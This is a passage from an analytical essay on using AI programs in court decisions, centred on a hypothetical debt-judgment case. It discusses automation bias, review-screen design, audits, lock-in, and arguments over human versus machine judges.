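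This result is a warning for debt cases. If the program marks six of the seven requirements and leaves the time limit blank, a hurried reviewer may assume the time limit is not a problem, and missed defects are already the main problem in Los Angeles. The wording of the notice may help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that the information people received about the system's prediction and its decision to defer significantly affected their accuracy. A court could try the notice "The program has not checked the time limit. Find the last payment yourself."

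*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) combines the two remedies. A person first predicts whether a defendant will break the terms of release, and the program shows its estimate only if that seems likely to improve on hers. The program learns when to show its estimate from past cases with known outcomes. A court has no such outcomes for a question like Ortega's unless it pays people to re-read files. A judge might also come to treat the absence of an estimate as approval of her answer.

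### Time, planted errors and the effort of disagreeing

Judges would probably resist a program's influence better with more time. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts moved their estimates towards the program's figure whether that made them better or worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. A minimum time per file can't ensure that anyone reads it, but a daily limit on files per person would at least remove the reason to hurry.

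It would also take a lot of time. At 30,000 requests a year, spending four minutes on each file would take 2,000 hours. Spending ten minutes, the limit in the students' trial, would take 5,000 hours. A compulsory 30-second wait would add only 250 hours, so it would be an easy measure for a court to test first.

A court could measure a reviewer's attention by planting known errors in a few files and counting how many the reviewer catches. Agudo's and Jabbour's teams both used deliberately wrong outputs in this way, though only in experiments. In live use, planting errors would make them less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. It would also provide enough cases to estimate a catch rate, since a good program makes too few real errors for that.

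Planting errors is difficult in practice because the court must remove every one before it gets into a ruling. The errors must also resemble the program's real ones, since a reviewer who spots a misspelled name may still miss a reversed fee. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the court must also count the correct outputs she rejects. Judges may reasonably object to their employer deceiving them, and using the results for discipline would give them a new reason to reject correct outputs.

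Disagreeing should take no more effort than agreeing. In Catalonia, officials use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They can accept its assessment by pressing one button, but the button for disagreeing leads to a further choice. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The buttons may not be the cause, since officials apparently also don't see the 18% figure.

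Green notes that some agencies deliberately make overrides harder by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each one. He thinks researchers should test whether this helps. It could make sense for a risk score that most judges override badly. For a legal question like Harrow's time limit, it would be better to ask the same of the judge whether she agrees or disagrees. Before pressing either button, she would click on the entry she takes to be the last payment.

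### Logs, hidden outputs and audits

A log of overrides is much more useful if it also contains the judge's provisional answers. The court can then find the files in which she changed her mind after seeing the program's output and have someone re-read them. Suppose there are 40 such files in a year, and she moved to the right answer in 30 and to a wrong one in 10. The program helped her on balance, and the 10 files show where it misleads her. Green also wants agencies to check overrides for racial differences.

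A court can measure the program's influence on judges' rulings by hiding its output in randomly chosen files, and a large court needs to hide only a small share. If Los Angeles hid it in one file in 20, it would have 1,500 such files a year, enough to estimate to within two or three percentage points how often its judges agree with the program when they haven't seen its output. Hiding only a few outputs may also make the measurement more accurate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges as more likely to follow a recommendation if they see one in more of their cases. If that is right, a trial that hides half of the outputs will underestimate the influence of a program that runs in every case. The clinicians' behaviour suggests that the court should also avoid telling judges when an output is hidden.

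Audits show whether the rulings are right, but auditing a debt claim requires someone to reread the file. In the Los Angeles study, three research assistants read each case, and each took about 14 minutes. Auditing 300 files a year this way would take about 210 hours, roughly a tenth of the time the court now spends on reviewing. If 4% of judgments have serious defects, the audit would find about 12 defective judgments and put the true rate between 2% and 6%.

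### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks improvements like these may help, but governments should not rely on them to justify using an algorithm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Agencies adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction. His second objection is that having a reviewer makes a bad program look safe. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. Green thinks officials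 who don't trust a program without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

He makes a similar point about Loomis's case. The court praised risk scores for improving sentencing but approved this one because it had not changed the sentence, and a score can't improve decisions if it is never allowed to change them.

Green proposes that agencies justify a program before adopting it, and that some uses be forbidden outright. For other uses, the agency could rely mostly on the program if it is reliable and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone if the program is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, they should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the program helps them. The agency would run experiments, ideally with laypeople first and then with the staff who will use the program, and publish its justification.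 The public or an elected body would then have to approve it, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it.

The Los Angeles default judgment study comes close to Green's first stage. It uses law students now, and a year-long study at the court is to follow. The Learned Hand pilots began without published results of that kind. Green's second stage is harder to transfer to courts, because a city council that approves judges' software gains some influence over judges who may rule on the council's own actions. Having a judicial council approve the software after inviting public comment would avoid that problem, but would somewhat reduce democratic control.

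In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks similarly argues that judges can't oversee high-risk systems alone, because of their professional duties, skills, motivations and biases. She would still involve them, but in a different way that she argues would satisfy the EU's AI Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues for dedicated oversight bodies because judges may lack full control over the systems they use.

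Even people who favour human oversight don't want it to be the only safeguard. Fink, who wrote a commentary on the Act's oversight article, warns in a podcast described by Universiteit Leiden (2026) that a human in the loop should not become an excuse for weakening the others. The European Data Protection Supervisor has published a checklist for testing whether oversight works. According to the law firm DLA Piper, one item is whether an organisation has a documented governance framework. Such a framework is easier to produce than experiments like Green's, but it is weaker evidence that anyone catches mistakes.

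### Mistakes that nobody thought to test for

An institution can test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. The Los Angeles audit covered seven requirements. Suppose the card statement in the file belongs to a different Maria Ortega, who lived at another address and did stop paying. Harrow's papers could be consistent with one another and meet all seven requirements, so they would pass an audit. But someone reading the file might notice that the court papers went to a different part of the county.

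Case-by-case review can also stop a ruling before it does harm, while an audit may find the mistake only after Harrow has taken Ortega's wages. Some reviewers do catch errors, as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County and the students in Los Angeles did.

Green would reply that nobody should assume this will happen in a particular court. He wants to require evidence that human review works, not to abolish it. The remaining disagreement is about mistakes nobody has imagined, since planting errors can't test in advance whether a reviewer would catch them. It seems sensible to keep a reviewer wherever a wrong ruling is serious and hard to undo, even without proof that she catches such mistakes, but not to treat her presence as a reason to adopt a program that fails its tests.

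### A specification for Ortega's file

Asking for a provisional answer on all seven requirements would use up much of the time the program saves. A court could ask for one only on the three requirements where a defect should stop the judgment altogether, which are the time limit, the sworn declaration and the chain of owners. The review of the time limit might run as follows.

| Step | What the judge sees | What the court records |
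|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The complaint, Harrow's request, and every payment, credit and fee on the statement in date order, with links to the pages | The list and the version of the program |
| First answer | A question asking which entry is the last payment and whether Harrow sued in time | The entry she picks, her answer and the time |
| Program's answer | The program's verdict and the entry it used, or a notice that it has not checked; in one file in 20, this step does not appear | The program's answer, and whether she saw it |
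| Final answer | Two equal buttons, a request to click on the supporting entry whichever she presses, and a box for any other problem | Her answer, any change from the first one, and her comments |
| Signing | A draft that follows her final answer; she can't sign while a requirement is unanswered | The signed ruling and her edits |
| Audit | Later, the results for her own files | Independent readings of 300 random files a year, plus those in which she changed her answer |

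With this screen, Ortega's judge would see the $40 payment in January and the $29 credit in March a few lines apart, and would have a fair chance of picking January. If she did, the program's "Satisfied" would conflict with the answer she had already given, and she would have both entries in front of her when she decided whether to keep it.

If she picked March herself, her choice would match the program's and the ruling would go out. The random audit would have only about a 1% chance of including Ortega's file. But if the same mistake had produced wrong rulings in 200 files that year, the chance that the audit would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The court could then search its records for the others, including Ortega's.

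## Is sharing the decision better than leaving it to one of them?

The review proposed for Ortega's file would create a lot of work for a court. Judges answer twice, managers hide some outputs, and other people re-read hundreds of files, all so that a judge and a program can work on the same question. A court could avoid most of this work by leaving the question to one of them. Some writers would leave it to the judge, others would leave it to whichever performs better, and some think that mixing the two is worse than using either alone.

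### Why a person should decide

Many objections to AI judges concern faults such as invented citations. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, expects developers to fix those faults, so he rests his case on something else. He writes about construction disputes in England, but his argument would apply to any ruling that the state enforces:

1. When the state forces someone to obey a ruling, a person must be able to answer for that ruling.
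2. Answering for a ruling means standing by its reasons, accepting criticism and acting differently in future.
3. A program can't do this, however accurate it is.
4. The state should therefore not enforce a program's output unless a person has adopted it as their own.

To be legitimate, he argues, a ruling needs only a responsible human author and a process that a court can supervise. Wisdom and empathy make a ruling better, but he does not claim that judges are always wise or sincere. He can therefore answer people who point out that judges' written reasons often leave out what moved them. A judge who hides her real reasons has failed to meet a standard that applies to her but not to a program.

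The best reply is that Ortega gains little from having someone to hold responsible. A wrong date costs her $2,350 whoever is responsible for it, she can't sue the judge, and a higher court could correct a program's mistake just as it corrects a judge's. The court could also take responsibility for its program. Meliniotis calls that a legal fiction, but the law already holds companies and ministries responsible for decisions no single person made.

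English courts also enforce some decisions that no human made. When a defendant in the online money claims service admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm orders the instalments, as Meliniotis himself notes. Either side can ask a judge to reconsider. The debtor does not seem to lose anything by this. Meliniotis's argument is more convincing when the parties disagree about who is right. He would let a contract tie a price to a published index, because someone only has to look up a number, but he would not let the parties agree in advance to obey whatever a program decides about their dispute. They could still settle on the program's terms after reading its answer, because they would then be agreeing to a result they had seen.

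Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a different argument, based on democracy, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that he could one day face a jury himself, and this makes judging a form of self-rule. A program can't take part in self-rule, even if its results are better, because nobody can put it on trial. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

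In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable for its effects, and that AI judges might achieve the same effects in another way. For example, role-reversibility could protect against selfish judges, because a judge who might be evicted herself has a reason to apply eviction law fairly. A program cannot be evicted, so it may not need that reason. The disagreement therefore depends on whether role-reversibility matters only for its effects. If self-rule is valuable in itself, a program cannot replace a role-reversible judge just by producing equally fair rulings.

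The role-reversibility argument is much more persuasive for criminal juries and sentencing than for Ortega's case. Harrow could in theory sue Ortega's judge, but debt buyers pursue few people on a judge's salary. The time limit also leaves no room for mercy, since the judge must refuse a late claim and can't refuse a timely one out of pity. Even where the argument is strong, it requires the judge to think about the ruling. The fact that she could end up in court herself won't affect a draft she signs unread.

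### Why the better performer should decide

Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that we should in principle accept a program as a judge if it writes better rulings than human judges do. His test is whether its opinions would regularly beat those of human judges in writing competitions, and it must also be secure against hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports him saying in a Stanford lecture that a preference for human judges becomes hard to justify once their work has been shown to be worse. According to Crootof, he also thinks nobody needs to know how the program reached its result if the reasons it gives are persuasive enough.

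Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to tests of this kind. He argues that a valid ruling must rest on the right sort of reasons, and that even a program that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh's defenders could answer that human judges don't always meet this requirement either. In the war crimes experiment, federal judges wrote about a precedent that had made no detectable difference to their decisions.

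A more practical weakness of Volokh's test is that persuasive reasons can be wrong. Suppose a panel compares two opinions in Ortega's case. The program writes fluently that she last paid in March, and the judge writes, less fluently, that she last paid in January. Panel members who haven't seen the card statement may well prefer the program's opinion. To avoid this, someone must give them the file, which makes the competition a test of accuracy as well as writing. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* argues that the accuracy of human and robot judges is difficult to compare in any particular area of law.

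Looking only at rulings can also miss how people respond to them. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* warns that a program might seem equivalent to the judges it replaces but still have different effects later. For example, if debt buyers learned that a court's program counts every credit as a payment, they could post a small credit to each account before the time limit ran out. This might fool a judge once or twice, but the program would accept it every time.

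Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute and nothing else, have to welcome machine judges. He imagines a country founded in 2030 where people write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model could also give advisory opinions before anyone acts. Harrow could then have learned, without suing, that its claim was too late.

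That conclusion follows only if the wording of the law determines the answer. In the speed limit experiment, programmers who all coded the letter of the law still wrote programs that issued very different numbers of tickets. A language model would also have to choose between readings, and whoever selected the model would have some influence over that choice. So a textualist could accept Kieffaber's whole argument about consistency and still want to know who picked Judge.AI.

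### A right to a good machine decision

Huq takes a narrower position and would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". A well-calibrated tool, in his sense, must not only give percentages that match what happens but also avoid flawed training data and meet the usual performance standards of its industry. He leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would add to these requirements.

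Huq doubts that individuals are a reliable enough safeguard against automated errors, and he suggests frequent audits instead of a right to human review. He considers one case that seems to support such a right. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. But a right to human review would help only people who asked for it, and Ortega, who has answered none of her court papers, probably would not have asked.

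Another objection is that programs treat people as members of a group. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, reasonably believes that the screen is blue now. A friend who has just seen it believes the same, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. If courts punished people on statistical evidence like the owner's, punishment would deter less, because it would not depend on what each person had done. Huq accepts this but replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict events, not to establish what happened.

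His reply doesn't cover Ortega's case, which is about the past. A program that reads her card statement correctly is like the friend. A program that marked the time limit as met because most debt buyers sue in time would be like the owner. She could reasonably complain about that, even if the program was right about nearly everyone else.

Huq limits his proposal, because he considers machine decisions unsuitable where there is too little past data, where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision has an ethical or normative element. These limits exclude much of what courts decide at trial, but not the predictions made for bail and sentencing. Wu thinks bail and sentencing are among the last decisions courts should automate. Huq looks at whether a program has something to predict, while Wu is more concerned with how much a mistake would matter. A right to a well-tested program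 therefore seems a useful addition where courts already use programs, but it doesn't determine which decisions courts should give them.

### When two can do better than one

The main argument for sharing is that a judge and a program can correct each other's mistakes. Crootof describes the hope that programs would make justice cheaper and more consistent, while judges would handle unusual cases and have more time to think.

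This works only under certain conditions, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose a judge and a program each get the time limit wrong in 10% of cases, and each answers without seeing the other's answer. The only possible answers are yes and no, so they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Let b be the share of cases in which both are wrong, d the share in which they disagree, and s the share of disagreements that end with the right answer. Then

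errors after sharing = b + d × (1 − s)

| Disagreements that end with the right answer | Unrelated mistakes (b = 1%, d = 18%) | Many of the same mistakes (b = 6%, d = 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 1% | 6% |

Sharing a decision between a person and a program gains nothing if a coin toss would settle their disagreements just as well. If one of them is better than the other, sharing helps only if the court settles disagreements correctly more often than it would by always siding with the better one. People often fail to do this, which would explain why, in the pooled experiments, people working with a program did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

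The table also shows why the judge should answer first. If she reads the program's summary before forming a view, she will share more of its mistakes, and the court's results will move from the middle column towards the right-hand one.

Sharing the decision looks most promising for questions like Ortega's, because when the judge and the machine disagree, the judge knows which page to check, and that page usually contains the answer. With a risk score, there may be no such page. If a judge thinks a man will come back to court and the score suggests he won't, she can look for facts that the score leaves out, but she can't find out from the file whether she or the score is right.

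### Why mixing them may be worse than either

Someone who accepts all this could still object to having a judge and a program work on the same step. A legislature that openly lets a program decide cases has to pass a law, and people will ask how often the program is wrong. A court that calls its program an assistant can avoid both, because it expects the judge to catch mistakes. If judges then defer to the program, it decides cases anyway, but after weaker tests than it would have faced if it had openly been given that power. Green's point is that a reviewer can make a bad program look safe. This objection goes further, because it implies that a shared decision can be worse than a fully automated one.

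The argument depends on how much judges defer. They often don't defer to risk scores, and even a judge who catches only a few serious errors may prevent harm that a program alone would cause. The point about weaker tests is harder to answer, but it is an objection to how courts buy software. A court could meet it by testing a program that assists judges as thoroughly as one that would decide alone.

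Meliniotis thinks mixing human and machine judgement threatens adjudication from within. Once a program writes the first summary, its choice of what matters shapes how the judge sees the dispute. If its summaries keep looking plausible, she has less reason to work through the papers herself, and she gradually goes from author to editor to "mere publisher". Eventually, people will assess her rulings by how well they match the program's analysis, and nobody will be able to explain why she is still needed.

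His example is the AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association's international centre offers for two-party construction disputes without an oral hearing. The program summarises the parties' cases, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate. The program then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. Most courts don't ask the parties to check a summary in this way, but Meliniotis expects the safeguard to weaken because opponents rarely agree and institutions want speed.

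He would therefore let programs do clerical work and, at most, help to express conclusions the decision-maker has already reached. He would not let them summarise submissions, identify the issues or weigh evidence. That is stricter than Quebec's guidelines, which allow purely descriptive summaries. He compares a program to an old friend, whom an adjudicator may not consult about a live issue without telling the parties. But judges consult their clerks all the time without telling anyone, so the comparison works only if a program is more like the friend than the clerk.

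His prediction is plausible but not inevitable, and his principle permits more than he does. He accepts a machine's output if a person adopts and owns it. A judge arguably does this in Ortega's case by reading the program's draft, opening the statement, understanding both entries and then correcting or signing the draft.

Another way to avoid mixing is to give each step entirely to either the judge or the program. In Ortega's case, the program could turn the scans into text and list every entry on the statement, the judge could pick the last payment, and the program could count the days. The court could test each of the program's steps separately, and everyone would know who had chosen the date. If a step can't be separated cleanly, such as a summary that has to select what matters, the court would have to assign it to the judge or the program, even if that meant banning the program from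 it.

Such a division makes responsibility much clearer, but it loses the mutual correction that was the reason for sharing. If the judge picks March by mistake, no program will flag the entry as a reversed fee. For most of the work in a debt file, this division seems better than a draft that the judge edits, but two independent answers seem worth the extra time on the few questions that can defeat a claim.

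### How a rule gets locked in

Lock-in is the difficulty of changing a legal rule once it is part of software that courts depend on. Crootof thinks it could slow the development of the law even if each ruling looks acceptable.

Suppose programmers build the four-year limit into the Los Angeles program and define the last payment as the most recent payment of any size. Judges read the rule that way at the time. A few years later, some debt buyers start persuading people to pay $5 on old debts, because each payment gives the buyer another four years to sue. (This example is invented.)

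Without the program, a judge who thought this unfair might refuse such a claim and explain why a token payment shouldn't count. Other judges might follow her, and one of them might extend the idea to $10. The common law, which judges develop through their rulings, often changes through many small decisions like these. Judges also learn during their careers, and younger judges with different views replace those who retire.

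With the program, the same claims arrive marked "Satisfied". Nobody has updated it to reflect changing opinions, and a program that had learned from past rulings would repeat those rulings. Crootof mentions Amazon's program for screening job applications, which learned from the company's past hiring and gave women lower scores. The court would have to pay for regular updates, which it might not have budgeted for.

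A judge could still override the program, but overrides are meant for unusual cases. Once token payments become common, she would have to reject its answer several times a week. She may also stop noticing that she has a choice. The question on her screen is whether there was a payment within four years, and after a while that test may seem to be simply the law. Crootof compares this to the highways and railway lines that American communities built after 1948 to keep neighbourhoods segregated. People now often describe that segregation as a matter of choice, because the decisions behind it are hard to see.

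If the judges eventually agree that the definition should change, the court has to persuade its managers, pay the supplier and test the program again. Debt buyers who profit from the old definition can lobby against the change. They also have more influence over what gets fixed. Crootof cites an argument by Susan Morse that people mostly challenge government systems for being too strict with them, which gives the systems' designers a reason to err towards leniency. In default cases only the claimant is present, so Harrow will complain if the program wrongly rejects its claims, but Ortega won't complain if it wrongly accepts them.

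One reply is that law has always kept old choices in place. Precedent binds judges to past rulings, and a printed court form can keep an outdated question in use for decades. Software can also make some changes easier. If the legislature cut the limit from four years to three, the Los Angeles court could change one number and apply the new rule in every courtroom the next morning, without retraining anyone.

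This reply works well for changes that somebody announces, but less well for gradual ones like the change in attitudes to token payments. A judge can depart from a precedent by explaining why her case is different, and the next judge can use her explanation. Clicking "override" gives the next judge no such explanation unless the court records and publishes her reasons, which it could do quite cheaply.

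Since Crootof wrote in 2019, language models have weakened the technical part of the problem. The Los Angeles assistant works from questions in ordinary language, which lawyers can rewrite without a programmer. Budgets, contracts and habits are still obstacles. There is also a new risk in the opposite direction. A supplier that replaces its model could change how a court's program interprets "payment" without anyone at the court deciding to change it.

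Lock-in can also be useful. People make constitutions hard to amend to protect some rules from later pressure, and Crootof accepts that a society could choose to protect a rule through software for the same reason. The problem is that private companies often make that choice now. She reports that Volokh would replace AI judges every three years to keep up with changing values. Courts could apply the same idea to decision aids by letting each coded rule expire unless judges renew it.

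### Would courts come to value different things?

Software may also change what people want from courts. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), distinguish between equitable justice, which relies on discretion and moral judgement in each case, and codified justice, which favours standard treatment. They argue that AI adjudication and codified justice reinforce each other. Programs are efficient and at least look impartial, so courts adopt them where standard rules already apply. People then get used to standard treatment and begin to see discretion as a fault, which makes the next program easier to adopt. According to a review on Jotwell, they see law and technology as changing together, rather than law responding to changes in technology.

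They expect the largest effects in criminal justice and appeals, where people often think discretion matters most. Judging may also attract different people. Crootof reports their suggestion that the job could become less appealing if it came to consist mainly of applying rules to facts.

Nobody has yet measured such a change in a court's values, though the finding that people give more weight to risk after seeing a risk score is limited evidence for one. Codified justice is also much older than AI. American sentencing guidelines were meant to standardise punishment long before courts had language models, so a court that becomes more rigid after buying software may already have been growing more rigid before.

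More codified justice would help Ortega, because California has precise requirements for default judgments and nobody applied them to her file. Discretion did not serve defendants especially well in the mid-Atlantic bail study either, where most judges did worse than the score they overrode. Losing discretion would matter more in sentencing, where two people with the same record may deserve different treatment for reasons that no form covers. Re and Solow-Niederman's warning is therefore most useful to a court considering whether to extend a successful program from debt cases to criminal cases.

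### What perceived fairness can show

People's reactions matter because courts need people to accept their rulings. Meliniotis cites research by Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept losing if they think the decision-maker listened, treated them with respect and took their arguments seriously.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people extend this trust to machines. In two experiments, people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could understand how it had decided, so they were objecting partly to the procedure and not only to the judge being a machine.

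An unpublished study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof cites, found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But it mattered far more to them whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party. Either telling people about the automation or adding human oversight removed the loss of legitimacy from using AI.

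Findings like these can help a court predict whether people will accept its rulings, and they suggest that notice and hearings are worth paying for. They can't show whether the rulings are right or whether the court has the authority to use a program. Huq gives an example of how far opinion and performance can diverge. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. It went back to relying on human decisions and found far fewer.

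The result about human oversight is the least reassuring for shared decisions. If people trust a decision more because they know someone oversees it, a judge who signs every draft unread could win as much trust as one who opens the card statement, because people outside the court can't tell the difference.
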